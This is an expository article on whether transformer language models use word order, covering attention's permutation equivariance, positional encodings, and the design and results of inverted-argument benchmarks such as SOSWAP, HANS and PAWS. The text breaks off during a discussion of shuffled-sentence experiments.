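# Word order and reversed arguments in transformer language models

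## Word order, relations and reversed arguments

English marks who did what to whom mainly by word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, and only their order shows who was bitten. Transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict words from the words around them, and much of what a sentence is about can be guessed from its vocabulary alone. To test whether a model is also sensitive to word order, researchers use inverted-argument pairs like this one, in which two inputs contain the same words but the participants have swapped places.

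To tell the two sentences apart, a model has to do more than list their contents. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the point with digits: a "bag-of-numbers" for the sequence 2, 1, 7 is just as good a description of 2, 7, 1. The remedy they study is an older formalism, the tensor product representation, which attaches each item to its place in a structure before adding everything up. Write d and m for the vectors that stand for the dog and the man, and a and p for the vectors that stand for "the one who bites" and "the one who gets bitten". Adding d and m gives the same sum for both sentences. Binding them first gives

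- the dog bites: d ⊗ a + m ⊗ p
- the man bites: m ⊗ a + d ⊗ p

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The difference between the two lines is (d − m) ⊗ (a − p), which vanishes only if the dog and the man have the same vector or the two roles do. As long as the role vectors are linearly independent, a simple multiplication also recovers whoever fills a given role, which amounts to answering the question "who bit?". A transformer need not store sentences in exactly this form. It does need something that carries the same information, and the field calls this binding: keeping track of which item fills which role.

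### Relations and roles

A relation R(a, b) holds between two arguments in a given order. In "Anna is the mother of Ben", Anna is the first argument and Ben the second. Swapping them gives "Ben is the mother of Anna", which cannot be true if the original is. A relation that never holds in both directions is asymmetric. "Is married to" is symmetric, because if Anna is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Anna. Many relations are neither. If a man bit a dog, the dog may or may not have bitten him. The converse of a relation states the same fact with the arguments swapped. "Parent of" is the converse of "child of", so "Anna is the parent of Ben" and "Ben is the child of Anna" are either both true or both false. Anyone who builds a test needs to know which kind of relation it uses, because a model should give a true sentence and its reversal the same verdict if the relation is symmetric, but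 different verdicts if it is asymmetric.

Linguists call the participant that acts in an event the agent and the participant that undergoes the action the patient. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, start from sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and change them in two ways. "The author was saved by the lawyer" reverses the order of the nouns but keeps the roles, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the active construction but swaps the roles. Lawyers and authors are equally likely to save each other, so world knowledge doesn't indicate who saved whom. A model that had learned only that order matters would distinguish both altered sentences from the original, but it would have no basis for treating the passive one as the paraphrase.

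Sensitivity to word order does not amount to an understanding of roles. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) shows that a model can learn which nouns go on each side of an active verb but fail to carry their roles over to the passive. Wilson and Frank taught people and several language models a made-up verb, "blorked", using only active sentences, with one group of four nouns as subjects and another group of four as objects. They then tested the verb in the passive. For models that predict text from left to right, they compared the probability of a sentence with the nouns in the right places against that of the same sentence with the nouns exchanged (an inverted-argument pair). When the nouns suggested no existing verb (white things as subjects, red things as objects), every model did worse in the passive than in the active,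 while people showed no reliable drop. The models succeeded only when "blorked" could be given the meaning of a familiar verb. The largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so further testing is needed to know whether the result applies to frontier systems.

### Bag-of-words behaviour

Let x be a sequence of words, π any reordering, and πx the same words in the new order. A model f shows bag-of-words behaviour if

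f(x) = f(πx) for every reordering π.

If a model ignores word order, its output depends only on which words occur and how often. Swapping two arguments only reorders the words, so such a model must give identical outputs for R(a, b) and R(b, a). A program that only counts words has this property by construction, and researchers use such programs as order-blind baselines to see how high a test score can go without word order.

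The definition is so strict that a difference in the sixth decimal place between two outputs is enough to violate it, though such a difference would be no evidence that the model had understood anything. Most experiments on real models therefore use a looser and more useful test, which is whether the output changes by enough, and in the right direction, when the arguments swap places.

### Why attention alone is blind to order

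There is a particular reason to ask this of transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, its embedding. Layers of self-attention then mix these vectors. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between token i and token j is

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

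with d the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Here i and j only label the tokens. Where the tokens stand in the sentence does not enter the calculation.

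A toy example shows this with the sentence "dog bit man", where the embeddings are dog = (1, 0), bit = (1, 1) and man = (0, 2). Each token's query, key and value equal its embedding, and the scores are not divided by √d. For the token "bit", the scores are 1 with "dog", 2 with itself and 2 with "man". Softmax turns these into weights of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422, and the weighted sum is about (0.58, 1.27). If the sentence is reversed to "man bit dog", the query, keys and values for "bit" are the same, and the sum has the same three terms in a different order, so the output is still (0.58, 1.27). Likewise, the output for "dog" is (0.84, 0.73) whether it stands first or last. Reversing the sentence only reorders the output vectors to match the inputs.

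*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the general proof. If the token vectors are the rows of a matrix X and a permutation matrix P reorders them, the queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV. The table of scores S becomes PSPᵀ, and because softmax works row by row, the table of weights A becomes PAPᵀ. The output is then PAPᵀPV, which equals PAV because PᵀP is the identity. Permuting the inputs therefore permutes the outputs in the same way, a property called equivariance. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) extends the argument by induction to any number of layers.

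Equivariance means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs, so it differs from bag-of-words behaviour. But if the model combines those outputs into a single answer, for example by averaging them, the order is lost and f(x) = f(πx) holds exactly. Masked models, which learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, show the effect in practice. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from two words' internal vectors which word came first in the sentence. The probe was right about 80% of the time on the masked model RoBERTa, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on a version trained without position information.

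### How order gets in

Designers supply the missing information with position encodings. The oldest method adds a vector to each embedding that depends on the token's place, so that "dog" in first position and "dog" in third position enter the network as different inputs. Other methods leave the embeddings alone and add a term to the score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. According to Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, most open left-to-right models since 2022 have used rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. RoPE rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, with R(φ) a rotation by the angle φ,

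(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k.

The two absolute positions cancel, leaving the signed distance n − m. The sign matters most for reversed arguments, because a token one place to the left scores differently from the same token one place to the right. In the toy case with θ = 0.5, the score between "bit" and "dog" is 0.40 when "dog" comes just before "bit" and 1.36 when it comes just after.

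The causal mask in autoregressive models also makes their output depend on word order. These models predict each token from the ones to its left, and the mask sets the weight on every later token to zero. The output at "bit" is therefore a mixture of "dog" and "bit" in "dog bit man", but of "man" and "bit" in "man bit dog". The permutation proof no longer applies, because it assumed that every token could draw on every other. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) makes this point explicitly. The toy outputs at "bit" are as follows.

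| Position information | dog bit man | man bit dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.58, 1.27) | (0.58, 1.27) |
| Rotary encoding, no mask | (0.80, 1.07) | (0.43, 1.43) |
| Causal mask, no encoding | (1.00, 0.73) | (0.50, 1.50) |

In a network with only one layer, the causal mask alone cannot distinguish every word order. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) compares the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), which could stand for "dog man bit" and "man dog bit" in a language that puts its verbs last. At the final token, a single layer mixes the same three items in both sequences, so it produces the same output. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves more generally that a one-layer model without positional encodings predicts the same next token for any reordering that leaves the last token in place. A second layer removes this limitation because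 it reads the first layer's outputs, which already differ. In "dog man bit", the first layer processes "dog" alone and "man" together with "dog", while in "man dog bit" it processes "man" alone and "dog" together with "man". Irie adds that people who built language models before GPT-3 knew this well, and that later papers rediscovered it.

Autoregressive transformers can learn token positions without positional encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that a probe could read token positions from the hidden layers of models trained without them. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained small networks of this kind on tasks that are impossible without order, such as writing a string of digits backwards, and reached more than 90%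 accuracy. They also found that after one layer of causal attention, vectors at nearby positions resemble each other more than vectors at distant ones, even in a network with random weights. This pattern of similarity probably encodes the position information.

Most current models get position information from both the causal mask and a position encoding such as RoPE, and the two interact. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, note that under a causal mask the softmax divides by a sum over the tokens so far, which has two terms at the second token and fifty at the fiftieth. The attention weights therefore retain some information about absolute position, even where RoPE encodes only relative distance in the scores. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, they found absolute-position effects concentrated in roughly the first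 25 tokens, a range that includes a short test sentence with nothing before it.

Explicit position encodings may matter more during training than in the finished model. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with RoPE for 14,000 steps, then removed the encoding and trained for another 2,000. The network matched one that had kept RoPE throughout and beat one that had never had it. Some recent large models leave the encoding out of part of the network. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has none in the layers that span the whole text, and alternates these with layers that favour recent tokens. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) explain why this works in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. When a layer averages over a window of 64 tokens, the averages at neighbouring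 positions share 63 of their 64 tokens. Similarity therefore falls with distance, and later layers can use it to infer how far apart two positions are.

Modern language models are thus not blind to order by default. *Set-LLM* (2025) had to alter both the attention mask and the position encoding to make a model ignore the order of its inputs. But a network that can represent order may still make little use of it. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues that positional behaviour depends on what structure the training data makes useful, as well as on the encoding and the mask. If the vocabulary alone nearly always shows who did what, training does little to make a network use word order. Whether a given model uses it has to be tested.

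### Four failures that look alike

When a model stumbles on reversed arguments, the cause may be any of four things, and each calls for a different test.

The model may ignore word order and give the same answer to "Who did the biting?" for both sentences about the dog and the man, so that it is right about exactly one of them. It then scores 50% on a balanced set of pairs. It may score far higher on a set drawn from ordinary text, since dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs. Models rarely ignore order completely, and even those trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order.

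A model may also use word order correctly but treat an asymmetric relation as symmetric. From "Anna is the mother of Ben" it infers that Ben is the mother of Anna. On that pair it behaves like a model that ignores word order, because both models accept both statements. Questions about other relations distinguish the two models. If the model can identify who bit whom, it can use word order, and its error is about what "mother of" implies.

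The reversal curse is a model's failure to recall a fact in reverse. A model trained on "Anna is the mother of Ben" may be able to name Anna's child but not Ben's mother. This is close to the opposite of order-blindness, in which a model confuses two statements that differ. Here the model fails to connect two questions that rest on the same fact, which would not happen if it stored facts as unordered pairs. The failure also concerns memory, since the same model may answer easily when the sentence is in its prompt.

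A model may also favour whichever noun comes first. If it always treats the first noun as the agent, it will score perfectly on a test made only of active sentences, even though it reverses the roles in every passive one. Wilson and Frank cite a study of Korean passives by Shin and Mun, in which a Korean version of GPT-2 seemed to rely partly on such an agent-first rule. The architecture gives some reason to expect a bias towards early tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask increases the influence of earlier tokens from layer to layer, which works against RoPE's tendency to favour nearby ones. According to *LLM Biases* (2026), RoPE by itself can produce a positional bias without favouring either the earliest or the latest item. The direction of any one model's preference therefore has to be measured by presenting the same event with the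 agent named first and with the agent named last.

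## How inverted-argument tests are built

Different failures can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have to design tests in which each failure leads to a different score. They developed most of the method in 2018 and 2019, on two tasks where neural networks had come close to human performance. In natural language inference, a model sees two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two sentences mean the same. Both tasks compare two sentences, which makes it easy to pair a sentence with a copy whose arguments are reversed.

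*Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (Nie, Wang and Bansal, 2018) introduced SOSWAP. Its premises come from SNLI, a large set of inference problems based on image captions, and each hypothesis is a premise with the subject and object swapped. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which was built to catch models that answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a set of 108,463 sentence pairs in which the two sentences share most or all of their words. One example contrasts flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York.

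### Choosing a relation and its arguments

The test needs a relation whose meaning changes when its arguments are swapped. "The lawyer met the author" doesn't work, because the author also met the lawyer. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, therefore removed reciprocal verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", along with any verb followed by "with". Without such a filter, symmetric relations are easily included by mistake. In one PAWS candidate pair, the first question was why the music of the 20th century is so different from that of the 21st, and the second was the same question with the centuries swapped. "Different from" is symmetric, yet three of the five raters said that the questions were not paraphrases.

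Verbs such as "help" are neither symmetric nor asymmetric, so strictly speaking "The actor helped the judge" is neutral with respect to "The judge helped the actor". But in conversation, most listeners would assume the help went one way. Nie and colleagues expected their swaps to be contradictions, and people who labelled a sample of 100 chose contradiction for 84%, neutral for 14% and entailment for 2%. McCoy and colleagues avoided having to choose between contradiction and neutral by merging them into a single label, "non-entailment".

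The arguments must also be able to fill either role. The reversal of "A woman is using a large umbrella" is absurd, so a model can reject it without using the premise. Kim and colleagues tested for this problem by training a classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It correctly labelled 95.98% of the reversals made from image captions. When they instead swapped people's names, such as Lois Lane and Lola Lane in a claim about which was named after the other, accuracy fell to 15.94%. The drop may be partly due to the source of the names, a fact-checking set in which only 2% of the training examples were contradictions, so a classifier that found no cue in the hypothesis would rarely predict "contradiction". But the high accuracy on the caption reversals can only have come from the hypotheses themselves, and absurdity is the obvious cue.

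HANS avoids the problem with a small vocabulary of people, such as judges, actors and lawyers, who can plausibly call, see or pay one another. Recent researchers are not always so careful. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) includes control sentences in which the lawyer and the witness question each other, but also one in which the zebra hunts the lion and one in which someone puts the cabinet in the dishes. The paper used those sentences to compare a model's internal vectors. In a test that scored answers, a model could answer many of them from plausibility alone.

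A plausibility cue left in a test makes the test easier, so the cue casts more doubt on a model's success than on its failure. SOSWAP does not control for plausibility, but the models failed it anyway.

### Making the swap and checking the label

Nie and colleagues located subjects and objects with a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, and produced 971 SOSWAP examples. They also made 1,783 examples of a companion set, ADDAMOD, which moves an adjective: the premise might mention a small dog and a man, and the hypothesis a dog and a small man. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. A template fixes the correct label in advance, but the resulting sentences are rather uniform. Shuffling words at random is simpler than either method but mostly produces strings that are not sentences.

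The PAWS procedure gives more varied text. A program tags every word in a real sentence with its part of speech, and every name as a person, place or organisation. The tags form a template with slots, and the program refills each slot with a word or phrase of the same type from the same sentence. A language model scores the candidates, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one that differs from the original, provided its log-likelihood is no more than 3.0 below the original's. If the logarithm is natural, the swapped sentence can be at most about 20 times less probable than its source, so the threshold also removes absurd sentences. Only about 3% of source sentences remained after this process.

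Human annotators then accepted, corrected or rejected each new sentence without seeing its source, and about 88% remained. Five raters judged whether each remaining sentence was a paraphrase of its source, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed. The raters classified 12% of the swaps made from Wikipedia sentences as paraphrases, and 33% of those made from questions on the website Quora. If Zhang and colleagues had assumed that a swap always changes the meaning, they would have mislabeled these pairs.

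Some labels are still doubtful. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) found a PAWS pair about 568 guns in the Polish inventory in 1923, in which the second sentence swaps "Polish" and "wz.1902", the name of the gun. PAWS labels the pair as a non-paraphrase. A language model classified it as a paraphrase under three different prompts. Michail and colleagues think this classification is correct, though they concede that a very strict reading supports the PAWS label.

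### Counterbalancing and controls

If every reordered sentence in a test has the answer "no", a model can score perfectly by answering "no" whenever the words match and the order differs. The test therefore also needs items, usually passives, in which the order changes but the meaning stays the same. In HANS, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", while other passives come with a hypothesis that reverses the roles. Kim and colleagues paired ordinary passives with reversed ones, pointing out that ordinary passives alone would not teach a model that word order matters, because the correct label never changes.

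For PAWS, Zhang and colleagues obtained their matching paraphrases by back-translation, translating sentences into German and back into English and keeping results that shared most of their words with the original. Raters called 94.9% of these pairs paraphrases. Further pairs came from a simple rule that if a sentence means the same as its back-translation but not its swap, the swap and the back-translation also differ in meaning.

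Symmetric relations make a good second control. Kim and colleagues discarded reciprocal verbs, but a test-builder can keep them as a separate group where swapping the arguments should not change the answer. A model that has learned only that swapping arguments changes the meaning will wrongly classify "The author met the lawyer" as not following from "The lawyer met the author". Researchers who test text embeddings also vary lexical overlap and meaning separately.

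A counterbalanced test uses both orders of each pair of arguments equally often. If it contains "The lawyer accused the author", it also contains "The author accused the lawyer", so a preference for lawyers helps on one sentence and hurts on the other. Finally, researchers score the test by pair, giving a model credit only when it gets both sentences right.

### What four reference models would score

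Suppose a test has 100 counterbalanced pairs like the one about the lawyer and the author, with each sentence followed by the question "Who made the accusation?" That gives 200 active items, and putting the same sentences into the passive gives another 200. The test can also ask whether two sentences mean the same thing, which adds two groups of 100 items. One group places an active sentence beside its reversal (answer "no"), and the other places an active sentence beside its own passive (answer "yes").

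An order-blind model receives the same words for both members of a pair. Let p be the probability that it answers "the lawyer". That answer is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so the expected number of correct answers per pair is

p + (1 − p) = 1,

whatever p is. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gets exactly one item right in every pair, which makes 100 of 200 items and no complete pairs. If it draws its answers at random, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter.

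A model that uses only plausibility picks whichever noun is more likely to be the accuser. That choice also depends only on which words appear, not their order, so the model does no better on this test. A model that always picks the first noun gets the 200 active items right and the 200 passive ones wrong. A model that reverses the relation always names the accused, so it gets all 400 wrong.

| Reference model | Active items right (of 200) | Active pairs right (of 100) | Passive items right (of 200) | "Same meaning?" sentence and reversal (of 100) | "Same meaning?" active and passive (of 100) |
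|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-blind | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Plausibility-only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First noun is the agent | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Relation read backwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct reading | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The table is based on the assumption that the first two models ignore the words "was" and "by". Their rows are identical, so telling them apart requires splitting the items by plausibility. The plausibility-only model gets all the likely events right and all the unlikely ones wrong, whereas an order-blind model with no world knowledge would do about equally well on both.

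The order-blind model and the backwards reader both fail every pair, but only the backwards reader scores below 50% on single items. Let P be the share of pairs with both answers right and Z the share with both wrong. In the remaining pairs one answer is right, so the accuracy on single items is

P + (1 − P − Z)/2 = 1/2 + (P − Z)/2.

To score below 50%, a model must get both sentences in a pair wrong more often than it gets both right. Getting both wrong means naming the author in one sentence and the lawyer in the other, so the model's answer changed when the arguments swapped places. An order-blind model that always gives its most probable answer cannot get both wrong. A model that guesses randomly can, but it would get 60 or fewer answers right out of 200 less than once in ten million tests. A consistent score of 30% is therefore strong evidence that the model is sensitive to word order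 but interprets it the wrong way round.

A score near zero means something different when the test asks whether a sentence and its reversal mean the same thing. An order-blind model cannot distinguish the two sentences, so it always answers "yes" and is always wrong. A near-zero score therefore gives no sign that a model is sensitive to order, but it doesn't prove that the model is order-blind, since the model might detect the difference and treat it as unimportant.

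Paired scoring is still in use, and models can score much lower on pairs than on single items. *Lost with a Map* (2026) uses pairs of items about a value that changes during a conversation. The two items in a pair differ in which value is current, rather than in the order of a relation's arguments. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 43.4% of single items right but only 2.7% of pairs. If its errors on the two items had been independent, it would have got about 19% of pairs right. The formula above implies that it got exactly one item right in 81% of pairs, roughly as expected if it usually gave the same answer to both.

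### What the three sets showed

Nie and colleagues tested seven networks, all from before transformers became standard, which scored between 85% and 88% on SNLI itself. On SOSWAP they answered "entailment" for 85% to 99.7% of the swaps, and none chose "contradiction" for more than 5.5%. The highest figure came from decomposable attention, which matches words between the two sentences without any information about their positions and behaved almost exactly as predicted in the table. The other six had access to word order but made little use of it. They did about as badly on the moved adjectives, except for a network that compares short phrases, which got 45% of those right.

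HANS added a transformer to the comparison, Google's masked model BERT. After McCoy and colleagues trained it on the inference set MNLI, BERT scored 84% on that set but 0% on the HANS items where a sentence's subject and object swap places. Confusing wording can't account for this, because linguists who did not know the set scored 97% on a sample of HANS and crowdworkers scored 76%, with errors spread evenly over both labels. BERT and the other networks, by contrast, almost always answered "entailment".

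McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the training data. In MNLI they counted 2,158 examples where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't, so a model that uses it is right on 89% of these examples. About half of the 261 exceptions contain a negation in the premise, and a model can learn to handle negation as a separate rule. The researchers also note that BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects. On their reading, BERT had this information but didn't learn from MNLI that it mattered for inference. That explanation seems more likely than order-blindness, although the 0% result by itself is compatible with both.

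PAWS gave a similar result for paraphrase. BERT, trained on ordinary Quora question pairs, scored 90.5% on new pairs of that kind and 33.5% on PAWS pairs from the same source. Only 31.3% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are true paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" to "same meaning?" would score about 31%. The argument above, that a score below chance is evidence of sensitivity to order, therefore doesn't apply to BERT's 33.5%. All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 29% and 39%. The training data again explains these scores, because 80% of roughly 1,000 ordinary Quora pairs with exactly the same words were paraphrases.

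### What training on reversed pairs repairs

If the training data causes the failure, better data should remove it. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the Quora training set, and BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0% while staying at 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs. A baseline that counted words and adjacent word pairs improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS.

A model can make such accuracy gains without learning anything about word order. Decomposable attention, the order-blind model, also improved on the Quora part of PAWS, from 33.3% to 67.4%. About 69% of those pairs are non-paraphrases, so a model that switched from labeling nearly every pair a paraphrase to labeling nearly every pair a non-paraphrase would make the same gain. Only BERT and DIIN, the phrase-comparing network from the SOSWAP tests, clearly exceeded 69%. On the Wikipedia part, the word-counting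 baseline ended at 55.8%, exactly the share of non-paraphrases there. Scoring by pair would have revealed the problem in both models.

Kim and colleagues ran into a related problem. After training on passives and reversed passives, two of their models went from identifying 1% and 5% of the reversals to identifying over 98%. The hypothesis-only classifier had scored 96%, so these models may have learned little more than to recognise absurd sentences. On swapped names, where absurdity is little help, the same models improved from 3% and 0% to 62% and 75%. This is better evidence that they had learned to use word order, though the test contained only 69 examples.

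In the same experiment, decomposable attention went from 1% to 50% on the reversed passives, while its accuracy on ordinary passives fell from 83% to 73%. Accuracy fell because the model ignores word order. Each of the 722 reversals has a matching ordinary passive with the same words, and the model can be right about only one of the two. If it got half of those matching passives right, it must have got about 84% of the other 1,603 right, which is close to its earlier accuracy, so the whole loss came from the matching passives, where it had to guess.

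Nie and colleagues retrained ESIM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word, on each of their two sets separately, and it seems to have learned only the kind of change it was trained on. Training on swapped arguments raised its accuracy on new swaps from 2.1% to 99.1%, but only from 4.8% to 6.5% on moved adjectives. Training on moved adjectives raised its accuracy on those to 99.6% but left it at 1.0% on swaps.

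BERT did somewhat better with HANS. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to its training data but left out some of the categories. BERT generalized to a few of the missing categories, and it improved on another researcher's set of reversed comparisons, such as whether the cat is nastier than the dog. But when they withheld the passives that entail their hypotheses, BERT got 0% of them right, although models without the extra training had nearly always been right on entailed items. The training data still contained passives paired with role-reversed hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned to reject any passive premise, which a test without passive controls would not have revealed.

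PAWS training transferred partly between domains. On a measure that accounts for the model's confidence, DIIN scored 70.5% on Wikipedia pairs after training on Quora data that included PAWS pairs, compared with 46.0% without any PAWS data and 92.9% after training on Wikipedia pairs. PAWS training transferred poorly to other kinds of paraphrase. Michail and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual masked model, on PAWS and found an error rate of 15.2% on a translated version of the PAWS test. On 338 other pairs of very similar sentences, the error rate was 54.1%, while answering "no" every time would have given 32%. The model also accepted as paraphrases 46.6% of a set of pairs that people had rated as clearly different in meaning. One possible reason is that PAWS contains only pairs with high lexical overlap, so it provides no easy negatives for training. Replacing a quarter of the negatives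 with unrelated sentences helped a little, but replacing half made the model accept even more of the clearly different pairs, and Michail and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

### How later models do

Large autoregressive models answer such items from a prompt, without separate training for the task. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several. Answering "entailment" to every item would score 50%. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. Scores were poor without examples, rose sharply with the first one and levelled off at around ten, and larger models did better. A few examples can hardly teach a model English grammar, so the poor scores without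 them probably reflect the prompt more than the models' handling of word order. The examples may also correct a tendency to answer "entailment", which would raise the score without changing how the model processes sentences.

A HANS average also covers much more than swapped arguments. Two thirds of the items test other shortcuts, such as concluding from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" that the actor slept. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested models of the GPT-4 generation and found that the lexical-overlap items were the easiest for most of them. Gemini Pro scored below 50% on items like the one about the actor. Measuring how a model handles reversed arguments therefore requires looking only at its scores on the swapped-argument templates.

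Training can still bring the total close to perfect. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of preference training, which show a model better and worse answers to the same question. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored from 51.2% to 99.6% on HANS, depending on the method. The training set drew partly on HANS, so the high scores show that such a model can learn this kind of item, but not whether it would do as well on other kinds of reversal. For a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3%, even with examples in the prompt.

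On PAWS, small open models without special training still score well below the BERT of 2019. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) reports best scores of 68% to 71% for Spanish, Catalan and Galician. Michail and colleagues found error rates of 38% to 45% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the translated PAWS test, where always answering "no" gives an error rate of 44%. The rate depended on whether the prompt asked for "paraphrases", for semantic equivalence or for the same content, so some of the errors come from how strictly the question is read. The model also failed the passive control, answering under all three prompts that "The disaster saddened the girl" does not mean the same as "The girl was saddened by the disaster".

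None of these models is near the frontier of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest current systems would do. A newer model could also score high because its training data included the test, since HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019. Madaan and colleagues checked for this in two Llama-style models they trained themselves. They searched the training text for eight-token sequences that also occur in HANS and found almost none.

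## Shuffled sentences and benchmarks solvable without word order

HANS and PAWS consist of grammatical sentences, but in 2020 and 2021 several groups tested models on sentences whose words they had put in random order. The models mostly still gave the right answers. These experiments are a major source of the idea that transformers treat a sentence as a bag of words. Many of the test sentences came from GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks on which the masked model RoBERTa had passed the human baseline in July 2019.

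### Scrambling the GLUE tasks

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three masked models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on GLUE tasks, meaning they trained each finished model further on examples of one task. For the six tasks with two possible answers, they kept only test items that the model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of each label. Accuracy before shuffling was therefore 100%, and guessing would give 50%. They then shuffled the words of only one sentence in each item. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?"

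If p is the accuracy after shuffling, their sensitivity score is

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50).

A score of 0 means that shuffling made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it reduced the model to guessing.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy, words shuffled | Sensitivity | Accuracy, two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this acceptable English? | 50.7% | 0.99 | 71.8% |
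| RTE | Does the text entail the sentence? | 75.7% | 0.49 | 85.9% |
| QQP | Are two Quora questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 0.34 | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 0.32 | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 0.32 | 97.8% |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.21 | 94.3% |

On CoLA the models rejected nearly every scrambled sentence, so these networks can detect scrambling when the task requires it. On the other five tasks, 75% to 90% of their correct answers stayed the same after scrambling. That range slightly overstates the support for the bag-of-words view, because a model that predicted "no" for every scrambled question would still be right on half the items. But even if every "no" stayed the same, the models must still have predicted "yes" for at least 51% of the positive items in RTE and 79% of those in QNLI.

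Pham and colleagues also looked for what the models relied on instead of word order. In film reviews, it was often a single word. When the most influential word was listed as positive in a dictionary of opinion words, such as "thrilling", the review was always positive, and when it was listed as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that one word is enough to label at least 60% of the SST-2 test items. On QNLI, they found 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads that matched similar words in the question and the passage regardless of their positions. Switching off those 15 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

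The last column of the table is the closest this study comes to testing reversed arguments. One swap turned a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions into "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", and a RoBERTa model was still 99% confident that the same passage answered it. The column's scores are weaker evidence than this example because the swapped sentences kept their old labels. Swapping two nouns in a film review rarely changes whether the reviewer liked the film, so the 97.8% on SST-2 may reflect correct answers. The nouns were also chosen at random, so they may not have been arguments of the same verb.

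In a last experiment, RoBERTa first learned to tell real sentences from copies with two random words swapped, and it got about 95% of unseen sentences right. After normal fine-tuning, these models were 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to shuffling as before, but average accuracy rose by only one point on RTE and by less on three other tasks, and it fell slightly on SST-2.

### Reorderings that keep the right label

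In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) scrambled both sentences of each inference pair. They made 100 reorderings of each test pair in which no word kept its original position. The hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and RoBERTa still labelled it as entailed by the premise, which was also scrambled.

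They summarised the results with several "permutation acceptance" measures, of which three matter most here.

- Ω_max is the share of test items for which at least one of the 100 reorderings gets the correct label.
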